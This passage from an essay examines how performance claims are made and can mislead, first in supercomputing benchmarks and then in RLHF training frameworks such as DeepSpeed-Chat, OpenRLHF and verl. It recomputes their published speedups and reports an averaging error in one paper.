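| 20 | 8:18 | 0:16 | Cray, 31 times |
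| 40 | 9:11 | 0:26 | Cray, 21 times |
| 80 | 11:59 | 0:57 | Cray, 13 times |
| 160 | 15:07 | 2:11 | Cray, 6.9 times |
| 990 | 21:32 | 19:00 | Cray, 1.1 times |
| 9,600 | 31:36 | 191:50 (estimate) | nCUBE, 6.1 times |

The Cray was faster in all five cases that the authors timed on both machines. They extrapolated the sixth Cray time from a smaller run. Because the plot's horizontal axis was linear from 0 to 10,000 objects, the five measured comparisons fell in its leftmost tenth, and the rest of each curve was a straight line to the last point.

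The code run on the Cray used only one of the machine's four processors and had not been optimised. If using all four had made it four times faster, the estimate for 9,600 objects would have fallen to 48 minutes, and tuning the code to run another 1.5 times faster would have brought the Cray level with the nCUBE. Few programs gain that much from four processors, so the nCUBE may really have been faster at the largest size.

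The paper's text disclosed the missing optimisation and the extrapolation, which Bailey considered entirely professional. But managers who decided on purchases often saw only the plots. Bailey therefore proposed a guideline that authors who make a speed claim in an abstract should also state any important qualifications there.

### Fast arithmetic and slow solutions

The tenth item on Bailey's list is to "mutilate the algorithm" until it matches the machine. Scientists usually reported speed in megaflops, which depends on how quickly a computer does arithmetic and takes no account of how much arithmetic the chosen algorithm needs:

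time to solution = number of operations ÷ operations per second

An algorithm that keeps every processor busy can perform many operations per second and still take the longest to finish if it needs far more operations. Bailey gave the example of explicit solvers, which calculate each new value directly from values already known. They ran at high rates on parallel machines but often took much longer to converge than multigrid methods or implicit solvers, which solve for many new values together.

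In the 1992 paper, Bailey gave numbers for this from a published comparison of four methods for solving a convection-diffusion equation, which describes how heat or a pollutant drifts and spreads. These methods divide space into a grid of points and improve an approximate solution step by step.

The Jacobi method recalculates the value at every grid point from its neighbours' previous values, so it can update all points at once, which suits a machine with thousands of processors. But a change at one point reaches only the neighbouring points in each step, so errors that extend across the whole grid take very many steps to disappear.

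Multigrid also works on coarser grids, where a few points cover the whole area and a correction crosses it in a few steps. It then transfers the correction back to the fine grid. The coarse grids suit a parallel machine poorly because a grid with 1,024 points can keep at most 1,024 processors busy, even if the machine has 65,536.

| Method | Operations (billions) | Time (seconds) | Megaflops, all operations | Megaflops, Bailey's count |
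|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobi | 3,820 | 2,127 | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Gauss-Seidel | 1,210 | about 880 | 1,365 | 2.4 |
| Least squares | 259 | 185 | 1,400 | 11.5 |
| Multigrid | 2.13 | 6.7 | 318 | 318 |

Jacobi did arithmetic 5.7 times faster than multigrid but needed about 1,800 times as many operations, so it took over 300 times as long. A reader who compared only the usual megaflops figures would have chosen the slowest of the four methods over the fastest.

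The last column contains Bailey's remedy, which credits a program only with the operations that the best practical serial algorithm needs (serial here means written for a single processor):

credited rate = operations needed by the best serial algorithm ÷ measured time

The best algorithm here is multigrid, which takes 2.13 billion operations. Jacobi is credited with the same number, which over its 2,127 seconds comes to 1 megaflop per second. Every method is now credited with the same number of operations, so ranking by credited rate gives the same order as ranking by time. Scientists may still use an algorithm that does extra work, but that work no longer improves their score.

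Counting only the operations that the best algorithm needs depends on knowing that algorithm, and a better one may be found later. Petter Bjørstad and Erik Boman found that a conjugate gradient method could solve the problem in SLALOM, a benchmark of the period, with far fewer operations than the method others had used, although it performed fewer operations per second on many machines. Strassen's method multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the textbook method. Bailey estimated that using its operation count would cut the reported rate for a system of 16,000 linear equations by about a third. He also admitted to publishing rates for programs that used Strassen's method but calculating those rates from the textbook operation count. Bailey preferred to compare elapsed times directly, which avoids the problem.

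Changing the algorithm can also be the right decision. *Twelve Ways To Fool The Masses When Giving Parallel-In-Time Results* (Götschel, Minion and colleagues, 2020) discusses methods that simulate several stretches of time at once and then correct the errors this causes. These methods do more computation than an ordinary simulation and are much slower on one processor, but with enough processors they can finish first. A fair comparison measures how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

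Throughput in alignment training has the same weakness as uncorrected megaflops, because it counts even tokens the actor learns nothing from, such as those in GRPO groups where every answer earns the same reward. Sampling more answers per prompt can also raise throughput by keeping the GPUs busier, without bringing the model any closer to the target score. A correction like Bailey's would count only the tokens that the best known training recipe needs to reach that score, which amounts to comparing time to quality.

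The parallel is weaker for a choice between alignment methods. Jacobi and multigrid approach the same solution to the same equations, and a scientist can measure how close each has come. PPO and DPO produce different models, and there is no exact solution to check them against. DPO's training run is also shorter, whereas Jacobi performed operations at a high rate without finishing sooner.

### LINPACK and HPCG

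The choice of algorithm also affects which computer counts as the fastest. The TOP500 list ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers by LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how quickly a machine solves a dense system of linear equations, in which every unknown can appear in every equation. The rules require the program to perform the textbook number of operations, which excludes methods that use fewer, such as Strassen's.

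Most of the work in LINPACK is matrix multiplication. When a computer multiplies two matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, it uses each number 1,000 times, so the processors spend little time waiting for data and can come close to the machine's peak, the rate they would reach if they never had to wait. LineShine, a Chinese machine, scored 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) on LINPACK, about 80% of its peak (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026).

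Bell (1992) was already complaining in *Ultracomputers* that Linpack results came close to a machine's peak speed, and called the test "Linpeak". An NEC machine was then the fastest on it, running at 90% of its peak, but Bell thought a Cray got through more of the work supercomputer users actually had.

HPCG (high-performance conjugate gradient) solves a sparse system of equations, in which each equation contains only a few unknowns. Such systems arise when, for example, the temperature at one point depends directly only on the temperatures at the points around it. The processor does about one multiplication and one addition for each matrix entry it fetches from memory, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. HPCG scores therefore depend mainly on memory speed and, to a lesser extent, network speed.

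The table uses June 2026 results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), in petaflop/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). TOP500 reported no change among the ten leading machines in the November list.

| Machine | LINPACK rank | LINPACK | HPCG | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 3 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
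| Aurora | 4 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Alps | 10 | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

LineShine ranks first on both LINPACK and HPCG, but its HPCG score is a hundredth of its LINPACK score. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK, but Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast on HPCG. Both results are correct, so a buyer has to know which test is closer to the intended work.

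Alignment training includes both kinds of work. Scoring and updating process many tokens together and, like LINPACK, consist largely of dense matrix multiplication. Generation is closer to HPCG because the GPUs have to read all of the actor's weights, or 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, to add one token to each answer in a batch. A GPU's advertised peak speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it generates rollouts.

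Supercomputer operators report low-precision speed separately. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* gives El Capitan's score on a mixed-precision version of LINPACK as 16.7 exaflop/s, about nine times its standard result. That test does most of its arithmetic in low precision, then refines the solution to 64-bit accuracy, so the higher speed doesn't make the answer less accurate.

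### Speedups without times, and averages of ratios

Bailey chose the examples by hand, called them somewhat isolated and withheld the authors' names. The examples show how a comparison can go wrong, but not how often it does. Hoefler and Belli (2015) provided a count in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*. They sampled 120 conference papers on parallel computing, 95 of which had performance results they could assess.

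Of the 39 papers that reported speedups, 15 did not give the absolute performance of the base case, the run that the speedup is relative to. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a tenfold speedup cut the time from 100 seconds to 10 or from 1,000 seconds to 100. If another program does the same job in 50 seconds, only the first result is useful.

A slower program can have a better speedup than a faster one. Suppose a job has 10 seconds of work that only one processor can do and 90 seconds that the program can divide among 100 processors. The time falls from 100 seconds to 10.9, a speedup of 9.2. A wasteful version that needs 990 seconds for the divisible part falls from 1,000 seconds to 19.9, a speedup of 50, but still takes nearly twice as long on the same 100 processors. The first trick on Hager's updated list is reporting speedup instead of absolute performance, and the second is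 slowing down the code.

Götschel and colleagues deliberately constructed several misleading speedups. In one, they estimated a speedup of 7.1 by comparing 100 iterations of an ordinary method with 14 of a parallel one. The measured run time fell only from 44.3 seconds to 18.3, a speedup of 2.4. In another, they estimated a speedup of 6.2 with 32 processors on a simulation with 32,768 time steps. But 1,024 steps would have been just as accurate, and the same setup gave no speedup with that many. A less aggressive version of the method gave a speedup of 1.8.

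Averaging can distort a comparison even when every time is correct. Hoefler and Belli found 51 papers that summarised several measurements, and only four of them named the averaging method. The table shows why it matters, with invented times for one iteration of two frameworks:

| | Framework A | Framework B | A's speedup over B | B's speedup over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 s | 100 s | 2.0 | 0.5 |
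| Long answers | 200 s | 100 s | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of the two speedups | | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total time | 250 s | 200 s | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Averaging the speedups makes each framework look 25% faster than the other. A ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so a doubling raises the average more than a halving lowers it. The geometric mean, here the square root of 2.0 × 0.5, treats the two equally and gives 1, a tie. But a developer who runs each workload the same number of times will finish sooner with B.

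Hoefler and Belli's rule is to average the underlying times and then calculate one ratio, using the geometric mean of ratios only if the times are unavailable. For rates such as tokens per second, the correct average is the harmonic mean. If a system processes one batch of 2 million tokens in 200 seconds and another of the same size in 50 seconds, it has processed 4 million tokens in 250 seconds, or 16,000 per second. The ordinary average of its two rates, 10,000 and 40,000, is too high at 25,000.

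Times also vary from run to run. One trick on Bailey's list is to publish the best time for one's own system and the worst for the other. If two identical systems each take between 90 and 110 seconds, this produces an apparent speedup of 1.22. Hoefler and Belli ask authors to report a confidence interval, a range that indicates how uncertain the measured average is, whenever times vary. Times nearly always vary in reinforcement learning because the actor's answers differ in length from one iteration to the next.

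### Large clusters against a single thread

*Scalability! But at what COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) examined systems that use clusters of computers to analyse large graphs, such as the links between users of a social network. The builders of these systems had mostly shown that they ran faster with more machines. McSherry and colleagues instead compared the systems' published times with those of short, simple programs that ran in a single thread on one processor core.

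One task was PageRank, which scores each user by the links from other users. On a graph of about 1.5 billion Twitter links, four systems with 128 cores each took between 249 and 857 seconds for 20 rounds. The single thread took 300 seconds, and only one of the four systems was faster. Another task was to find groups of connected users. The same four systems took between 200 and 1,784 seconds, while a single thread running the same algorithm took 153.

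A better algorithm then cut the time from 153 seconds to 15. It goes through the links once and merges two groups whenever a link joins them. The cluster systems had programmers describe the work as messages between neighbouring users, and this algorithm doesn't fit that form well. As with Jacobi, people used a slower method because it suited the system.

McSherry and colleagues proposed reporting how much hardware each system needs to beat a competent single-threaded program. Some systems did not beat it in any configuration for which their builders had published results. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the graphs fit on one computer, and clusters can handle larger graphs and recover when a machine fails. Still, the builders had advertised speed, and on these graphs most of their customers would have got it more cheaply from one core.

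A model with 70 billion parameters does not fit on one GPU, so a framework builder can't run exactly this test. A plain script that trains a small model on a few GPUs would serve a similar purpose. The design of the graph systems kept programmers from using the best algorithm, which also gives some support to the premise that a framework limits which alignment methods developers use.

### Six questions about a speed claim

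A paper that leaves some of the following questions open may still be right. Bailey thought that some of the doubtful claims would largely have held up if the full facts had been known. But readers can't rely on a paper's speed figure until the answers are available.

1. Who ran the baseline system? The best answer is its own developers, or the new framework's builder with settings that those developers had a chance to correct.
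2. How new and how well tuned was the baseline? The paper should give the version and the main settings, and both systems should have had similar effort and the same numerical precision.
3. Is the workload realistic? Prompts and answers should vary in length as they do in real training, and the timing should cover whole iterations.
4. Does the paper give absolute times? With seconds per iteration and the number and type of GPUs, a reader can recalculate the speedup and compare it with other papers.
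5. Does the paper report variation? A 5% speedup means little if the builder timed three iterations and they differed by 10%.
6. Is the result as good? Complete runs from the same starting model should reach the same test scores, and if the alignment method differs too, the comparison should include harmful-response rates.

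## DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and verl: successive claims to be fastest

Between 2023 and 2025, the DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and verl teams each published timings in which their own framework was the fastest. Each team ran the competing frameworks itself, so its results depend partly on the versions and settings it chose for them.

### DeepSpeed-Chat's "over 15x"

Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023, when few developers outside the large laboratories could run RLHF. The paper *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi et al., 2023) described the system's engine as "over 15x faster than existing systems". It compared DeepSpeed-Chat with Colossal-AI, an open-source competitor, and with a plain setup that ran models from the Hugging Face library using distributed data parallel (DDP), PyTorch's standard way of training on several GPUs. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, DeepSpeed-Chat was 6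 to 19 times faster than Colossal-AI and 1.4 to 10.5 times faster than the plain setup. The 15x claim therefore fits only the better results against Colossal-AI.

Most of the gain came from generation. In training, DeepSpeed uses ZeRO, which divides each model's weights, gradients and optimizer states among the GPUs. Before a GPU can compute a layer, it has to collect that layer's weights from the others. This is acceptable in training, where thousands of tokens go through the layer together, but in generation the GPUs would have to collect all the weights again for every new token. DeepSpeed-Chat's Hybrid Engine therefore switches the actor to tensor parallelism for generation. Each GPU then keeps a slice of every layer, and the GPUs exchange only intermediate results, which are much smaller than the weights.

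The baselines were weak even for 2023. DDP keeps a complete copy of the model on every GPU, so it soon runs out of memory. Colossal-AI could not train an actor larger than 6.7 billion parameters on a machine with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. The speedups over Colossal-AI on that machine were therefore measured on models no larger than that, whereas Yao and colleagues advertised training costs for models with 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

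One of those costs was $290 to train OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, in nine hours on eight A100s. According to a footnote headed "Very Important Details", the figure covers only the third step of training, reinforcement learning, for one pass over the data with prompts and answers of 256 tokens. On a machine whose A100s had less memory, the third step took 10.8 hours, and the first two steps, supervised training and fitting the reward model, took another 2.75 hours. The reward model had only 350 million parameters. Answers of 1,024 tokens would need four times as many generation steps, so a developer with that workload could expect to pay far more than $290.

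The footnote is also inconsistent. It lists 131,900 prompts and as many answers, each 256 tokens long, which makes 67.5 million tokens, but it gives the total as 135 million. Depending on which total is right, the nine-hour run processed about 2,100 or 4,200 tokens per second. Still, Yao and colleagues did more than many who make speed claims, by giving absolute times and urging readers to check these details before making comparisons.

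HPC-AI Tech's *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI* reported that Colossal-AI ran at 7.73 times the speed of PyTorch on a single server. Multiplying this by even the lowest of DeepSpeed-Chat's speedups over Colossal-AI would make DeepSpeed-Chat 46 times as fast as PyTorch, but Yao and colleagues measured a speedup of at most 10.5 times. In their generation test with a 1.3-billion-parameter actor, Colossal-AI was slower than the plain PyTorch setup. Both companies may have measured correctly with different models and settings, but speedups from separate tests can't be multiplied.

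### OpenRLHF and vLLM

OpenRLHF kept DeepSpeed for training but generated answers with vLLM, an engine built for serving language models to many users. A language model normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Engines that reserve space for the longest possible answer waste much of the cache's memory. vLLM instead assigns memory in small blocks as an answer grows, which cuts the waste to less than 4%, according to Hu and colleagues. This lets a GPU work on more answers at once. vLLM also starts another answer as soon as a short one finishes, a technique called continuous batching.

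Early versions of OpenRLHF placed each model on its own GPUs and kept two copies of the actor, one for generation and one for training. This let several models work at the same time. For example, the actor and critic could train in parallel. However, some GPUs were idle during generation, and OpenRLHF had to send the new weights from the training copy to the generation copy in every iteration.

In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues reported speedups of 1.82 to 2.5 times over DeepSpeed-Chat on NVIDIA A800 GPUs. For the comparison, they had tuned DeepSpeed-Chat, fixed bugs in it and turned on optimizer offloading, which moves the optimizer states to main memory to free space on the GPUs. Few developers do this much work on a competitor's software, and it makes the result more credible than a larger speedup over an untuned baseline.

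With a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSpeed-Chat took 855.09 seconds and OpenRLHF 471.11. Faster generation accounts for about 85% of the time saved.

### verl's comparison with three frameworks

verl came from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. Sheng and colleagues wanted to generate and train on the same GPUs, as DeepSpeed-Chat did, but with less copying when the system changed from one stage to the other. Training works best when the software divides each copy of a model among many GPUs. Generation is often faster with more copies, each divided among fewer GPUs. Every GPU therefore has to obtain some extra weights before generation starts:

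weights to receive = share needed during the switch − share already held from training

An actor with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes. On 16 GPUs, verl might split each copy across eight GPUs for training and two for generation. Each GPU then holds an eighth of the weights during training and needs half for generation, so it receives another three eighths, or 5.25 gigabytes. verl assigns the slices so that the part a GPU holds for training is always included in the part it needs for generation, which avoids storing any weights twice. In DeepSpeed-Chat, each GPU holds a sixteenth of the weights and collects the rest, about 13.1 gigabytes, before discarding what it doesn't need.

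With 70-billion-parameter models, this design shortened the switch by up to 78 seconds per iteration. It also let generation use a different division of the model from training. For the 7-billion-parameter actor, generation took 60% less time with two GPUs per copy than with the eight used in training.

Sheng and colleagues compared verl with three frameworks on up to 128 A100 GPUs. Each test ran PPO with four models of the same size, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters across tests.

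| Baseline system | Version | verl's average speedup | verl's largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 0.14.0 | 3.67 | 7.84 |
| OpenRLHF | 0.2.5 | 3.25 | 5.93 |
| NeMo-Aligner | 0.2.0 | 12.52 | 20.57 |

These averages combine very different results. With 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, verl was only 1.68 times faster than OpenRLHF, which used large clusters better than small ones. With 70-billion-parameter models, verl was on average 9.64 times faster than the baselines.

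NeMo-Aligner, NVIDIA's framework for very large models, builds on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for dividing large models among GPUs (*NeMo-Aligner*, 2024). The version that Sheng and colleagues tested had no KV cache, so it reprocessed the whole text for each new token. For a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, this means processing about 1.6 million tokens instead of about 2,000. The slowdown is much smaller than this ratio because a GPU can process many tokens of existing text in parallel, but Sheng and colleagues still identified generation as NeMo-Aligner's main bottleneck.

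But the missing cache can't explain the whole difference. Generation took at most 81.2% of NeMo-Aligner's time, so even instant generation would have made it at most 5.3 times faster. At verl's average speedup of 12.52 times, NeMo-Aligner's other stages alone took more than twice as long as verl's entire iteration. Both systems could train with Megatron-LM's methods, so one possible reason is that NeMo-Aligner's settings were poorly chosen.

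### Fixed answers, no offloading and five iterations

Sheng and colleagues fixed every answer at 1,024 tokens for fairness, because some baselines might lack continuous batching and would lose time on answers of different lengths. This probably helped DeepSpeed-Chat and NeMo-Aligner compared with ordinary use. It helped OpenRLHF less, because OpenRLHF already had continuous batching through vLLM and lost that advantage over DeepSpeed-Chat.

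The results are consistent with this, because OpenRLHF's lead over DeepSpeed-Chat varied with who ran the test. In tests by verl's developers, verl was on average 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, which suggests that OpenRLHF was about 1.13 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. OpenRLHF's own developers had measured 1.82 to 2.5 times. The comparison is rough because it relies on a ratio of averages, and the versions and hardware also differed.

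Tests with fixed answer lengths also leave out the waiting that long answers cause in real training. *History Rhymes* reports that in reasoning workloads, where answer lengths vary widely, systems such as verl left more than 46% of GPU capacity idle. Developers whose models' answers vary this much in length shouldn't expect the throughput that Sheng and colleagues measured.

They left optimizer offloading off in every framework, again for fairness, but this setting did not suit every design equally well. OpenRLHF kept a second copy of the actor, and DeepSpeed-Chat briefly needed room for all of the actor's weights on each GPU. Both therefore had less spare memory than verl and might have gained more from offloading, although moving the data also takes time. verl did move its generation weights and KV cache to main memory between stages. This did not break the rule, which covered only optimizer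 offloading, but it shows that memory was scarce enough to matter.

Sheng and colleagues averaged their measurements over five iterations, after ten warm-up iterations. Because the answers were of equal length, each iteration involved the same amount of generation, so five are probably enough to establish a threefold difference. But five are too few to show what happens over a long run, when the actor may learn to write longer answers.

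Xibin Wu of ByteDance co-wrote both the verl and OpenRLHF papers, so the verl team included someone who knew the competing software well. This makes the comparison with OpenRLHF more credible. Sheng and colleagues did not retest Colossal-AI or the plain Hugging Face setup, because DeepSpeed-Chat's developers had already reported that both were slower.

### ReaL's comparison with all four

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024) soon tested newer versions of the same frameworks in *REAL*, comparing DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF, NeMo-Aligner and verl with their own system, ReaL, on up to 128 H100 GPUs. ReaL can move any of the models to different GPUs between tasks and divide it differently each time. With 64 GPUs there are more than 10¹⁶ possible plans, too many to try, so ReaL measures single layers for a few minutes, estimates how long each candidate plan would take, and searches for a fast one.

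ReaL's largest speedup over any of the four was 3.58-fold. By then NeMo-Aligner was at version 0.4.0 and used TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine for fast generation, so its earlier 12.52-fold deficit was for a version NVIDIA had since replaced. The two results aren't directly comparable because the GPUs and models were different. Some baselines also crashed or ran out of memory in some of ReaL's tests, so no speedup could be calculated for those cases.

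The result for verl also depends on configuration. Mei and colleagues ran it with FSDP, PyTorch's equivalent of ZeRO, whereas Sheng and colleagues had used Megatron-LM as the basis of their engine for switching between stages. Two tests of verl can therefore measure substantially different software.

Mei and colleagues also compared ReaL's plans with a conventional plan, run in ReaL's own software, that divided all models in the same way. ReaL's plans were 54% faster on average, and 81% faster with a context of 8,192 tokens. This comparison is a better test of the idea than the one with other frameworks because it removes most differences in code. Some of the gain still came from CUDA graphs, a general technique in which the GPU replays a recorded series of operations instead of waiting for separate instructions.

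The measurements covered 20 iterations, and Mei and colleagues left out error bars because the trials varied so little. They acknowledged that ReaL needs predictable workloads. If answer lengths change a lot during training, its time estimates may become inaccurate.

### OpenRLHF's averages over verl

In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues reported that OpenRLHF was now faster than verl, with average speedups of 1.22x to 1.68x. They tested OpenRLHF 0.8.5 against verl 0.4.0 on eight H200 GPUs. Both frameworks ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with verifiable rewards, at four maximum answer lengths from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

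Hu and colleagues printed the seconds per step for each case, so readers can check the averages. They defined each average as the geometric mean of verl's time divided by OpenRLHF's. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the calculation is

(28.5/25.5 × 74.3/51.0 × 202.8/136.3 × 511.1/328.6)^(1/4) ≈ 1.39

but the paper gives 1.68. The other two averages are too high as well:

| Actor | 1K limit | 2K limit | 4K limit | 8K limit | Reported average | Recomputed geometric mean | Ratio of total times |
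|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

No method of averaging could produce the reported 1.68, because the largest of the four speedups is 1.56. The last column, calculated by adding up the times before dividing, doesn't match the reported averages either. The team may have updated some of the times without updating the averages, but that is a guess. OpenRLHF was still faster in all twelve cases, so the error affects the size of its lead but not the ranking.

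The published paper still contains the error. The October 2025 revision and the version in the November conference proceedings have the same table, and the abstract in Hu and colleagues' official conference record gives the range as 1.22 to 1.68, with no correction.

Hu and colleagues wrote in the paper's discussion that OpenRLHF's advantage grows with model size and answer length, which doesn't fit the table either. The advantage does grow with length for the 14-billion-parameter model, but for the 7-billion-parameter model it falls from 56% at the 2K limit to 3% at the 8K limit. Hu and colleagues also attributed the speedups partly to DAPO, but both frameworks ran DAPO with the same settings, so it can't explain a difference between them.

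The test leaves some doubt about smaller differences in speed. The limits only cap the length of an answer, so the two frameworks may have generated different numbers of tokens. The paper reports seconds per step but no token counts or variation between steps. Hu and colleagues also set the local batch size to 1 throughout to avoid running out of memory. This is sensible for a large model with long answers, but a developer training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short answers would probably choose a larger batch. The two frameworks might not benefit equally from that change.

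### A baseline time from the earlier paper

The 2025 paper also reports that OpenRLHF ran PPO on 1,024 prompts 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. It lists DeepSpeed-Chat's time as 855.09 seconds, the same as in Hu and colleagues' first version. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a second, so the team almost certainly reused the old measurement. OpenRLHF's time fell from 471.11 seconds in the first version to 236.8 in the 2025 paper.

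The new speedup is therefore the product of two older facts:

855.09/471.11 × 471.11/236.8 ≈ 1.82 × 1.99 ≈ 3.61

OpenRLHF had been 1.82 times faster than DeepSpeed-Chat, and had since roughly doubled its own speed. Hu and colleagues stated that the hardware was identical, but gave neither the GPU type nor the model size for this test. If they ran the new version on the old A800s, the figure correctly compares it with an old DeepSpeed-Chat. It doesn't show how OpenRLHF compares with the DeepSpeed-Chat of 2025, and only readers who remember the paper's first version would know that the baseline is old.

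In the same paper, the team reported that OpenRLHF finished a GRPO run on school maths problems in 1,657 seconds, while TRL, Hugging Face's training framework, took 5,189 seconds, or 3.1 times as long.

### How both frameworks can be faster

verl's lead of 3.25 in 2024 and OpenRLHF's lead in 2025 can both be real, because the tests had little in common:

| | verl's test | OpenRLHF's test |
|---|---|---|
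| OpenRLHF version | 0.2.5 | 0.8.5 |
| GPUs | up to 128 A100s | 8 H200s |
| Alignment method | PPO with four large models | DAPO with verifiable rewards |
| Model size | 7B to 70B | 1.5B to 14B |
| Answer length | exactly 1,024 tokens | up to about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens |
| Faster framework | verl, 3.25 times on average | OpenRLHF, 1.15 to 1.39 times on average (recomputed) |

The software versions probably matter most. By 2025 OpenRLHF's models could share GPUs, as verl's did, instead of needing separate ones. verl used vLLM for generation and Ray for coordinating the GPUs, as OpenRLHF had done from early on. With such similar designs, the speed gap should shrink. A single update can also change speed by as much as the remaining gap. In 2025 verl's developers announced that one release was about 1.4 times faster than earlier versions.

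The number of GPUs can change the ranking even when the software stays the same. Sheng and colleagues used verl to reproduce how DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner place models on GPUs. With 13-billion-parameter models, DeepSpeed-Chat's arrangement, which puts all models on the same GPUs, was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. NeMo-Aligner's, which divides the models into two groups, was fastest on 96, and OpenRLHF's, which places the models separately, was fastest on 128. At that size, a fixed batch gives each GPU too little work if every model uses the whole cluster, so running several models side by side is faster.

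The alignment method matters for a similar reason. verl's model placement helps most when training uses four large models. DAPO has no critic, and verifiable rewards replace the reward model, so much of that advantage disappears. Similarly, Mei and colleagues found that ReaL's gains were more modest with GRPO than with other methods. GRPO generates answers in groups, which made the GPU batches larger and the conventional plan more efficient.

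The teams have mostly answered one another with new timings. Hu and colleagues come closest to a concession in the limitations section of their 2025 OpenRLHF paper, where they write that OpenRLHF "may not match the peak performance of highly specialized industrial frameworks". Earlier in the paper, they count verl among the industrial frameworks. verl's developers still advertised "State-of-the-art throughput" on its project page in August 2026.

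### What a buyer of computing time can conclude

Through 2024, these teams competed mainly over PPO, which needs more models than DPO or GRPO. Their competition therefore made a compute-intensive method faster. In Hu and colleagues' timings on the same 1,024 prompts, the 2025 version of OpenRLHF took less than a third as long as DeepSpeed-Chat. Sheng and colleagues also timed Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model, and found that verl sped it up too. Each comparison held the alignment method constant, so in this period at least, frameworks could not claim to be faster simply by dropping models.

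None of these speed comparisons measured how long each system took to train a model to a given quality. Mei and colleagues argued that this was unnecessary because the order of the computations was the same in every system, so the actor should learn equally well. That is reasonable for systems that finish each iteration before starting the next, as long as the implementations are correct. But OpenRLHF's developers had found bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat, so correctness is worth testing.

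The older PPO timings are also becoming less relevant. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, GRPO is now the standard among open-source developers, and most open-weight models are trained with some variant of it. OpenRLHF's 2025 test is closer to these developers' work than verl's test with four models of equal size, though both frameworks have changed since.

Absolute times let a developer estimate how much compute switching frameworks would save. At the 2025 timings, a 500-step run of the 14-billion-parameter model on eight H200s with the 8K limit would take 568 GPU-hours with verl and 365 with OpenRLHF, a saving of 203. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the saving would be less than 7 GPU-hours. Timing both frameworks for 20 steps each on the developer's own prompts would take about 37 GPU-hours with the larger model and 20 with the smaller one. The trial is worthwhile for the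 larger model, but for the smaller one it would use about three times as many GPU-hours as the switch could save.

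## How later framework papers choose their baselines and report their results

verl has become the usual baseline system for new training frameworks. Of six framework papers from 2025 and 2026, five report a speedup over it, and the team behind the sixth plans to test against it. Most of the six teams were trying to solve the same problem, that a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch.

Three of the systems are asynchronous, meaning that generation continues during training and the actor may learn from answers that an older version of it wrote. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lets each group of GPUs fetch new weights whenever it finishes its answers. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps several versions of the actor generating at once, so that the version that starts a long answer can finish it. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) sends small groups of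 finished answers to training immediately. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) also overlaps generation and training, but only within an iteration, so every answer comes from the current actor.

The other two systems wait for all the answers before training, as verl normally does. *DISTFLOW* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the central process through which verl sends its data. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the actor checks them all in one pass.

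### Answers to the six questions

The table compares the papers on the six questions drawn from the supercomputing disputes. In all six papers, the builders of the new system ran the baselines themselves.

| New system | Baselines and versions | Who set up the baselines | Workload | Absolute results | Variation in speed | Check on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminar | verl 0.5.0, AReaL 0.3.0, two designs rebuilt on verl | A team with seven of the verl paper's nine authors | Maths and tool use, answers up to 16K tokens, 16 to 1,024 GPUs | Throughput, in charts | None given (mean of 5 iterations) | Reward against time |
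| DistFlow | verl, no version | DistFlow's team | Maths, answers up to 4K tokens, up to 128 GPUs | Seconds for one step, throughput in charts | None given | Reward over 20 epochs |
| Periodic Asynchrony | verl, AReaL and MindSpeed-RL, all with dates | Lu and Luo | Maths, 1K to 16K tokens, 8 GPUs or 16 to 64 Ascend processors | Tokens per second per device | None given | Test scores and reward |
| DORA | Three designs rebuilt in-house | DORA's team | Maths, answers up to 30K tokens, 64 and 128 GPUs | Minutes and tokens per second | None given (mean of 5 iterations) | Reward over 100 steps |
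| Relax | verl, no version | Relax's team | Maths, answers up to 20K tokens, 16 GPUs | Seconds per step | Chart of 195 steps | Reward, in separate tests |
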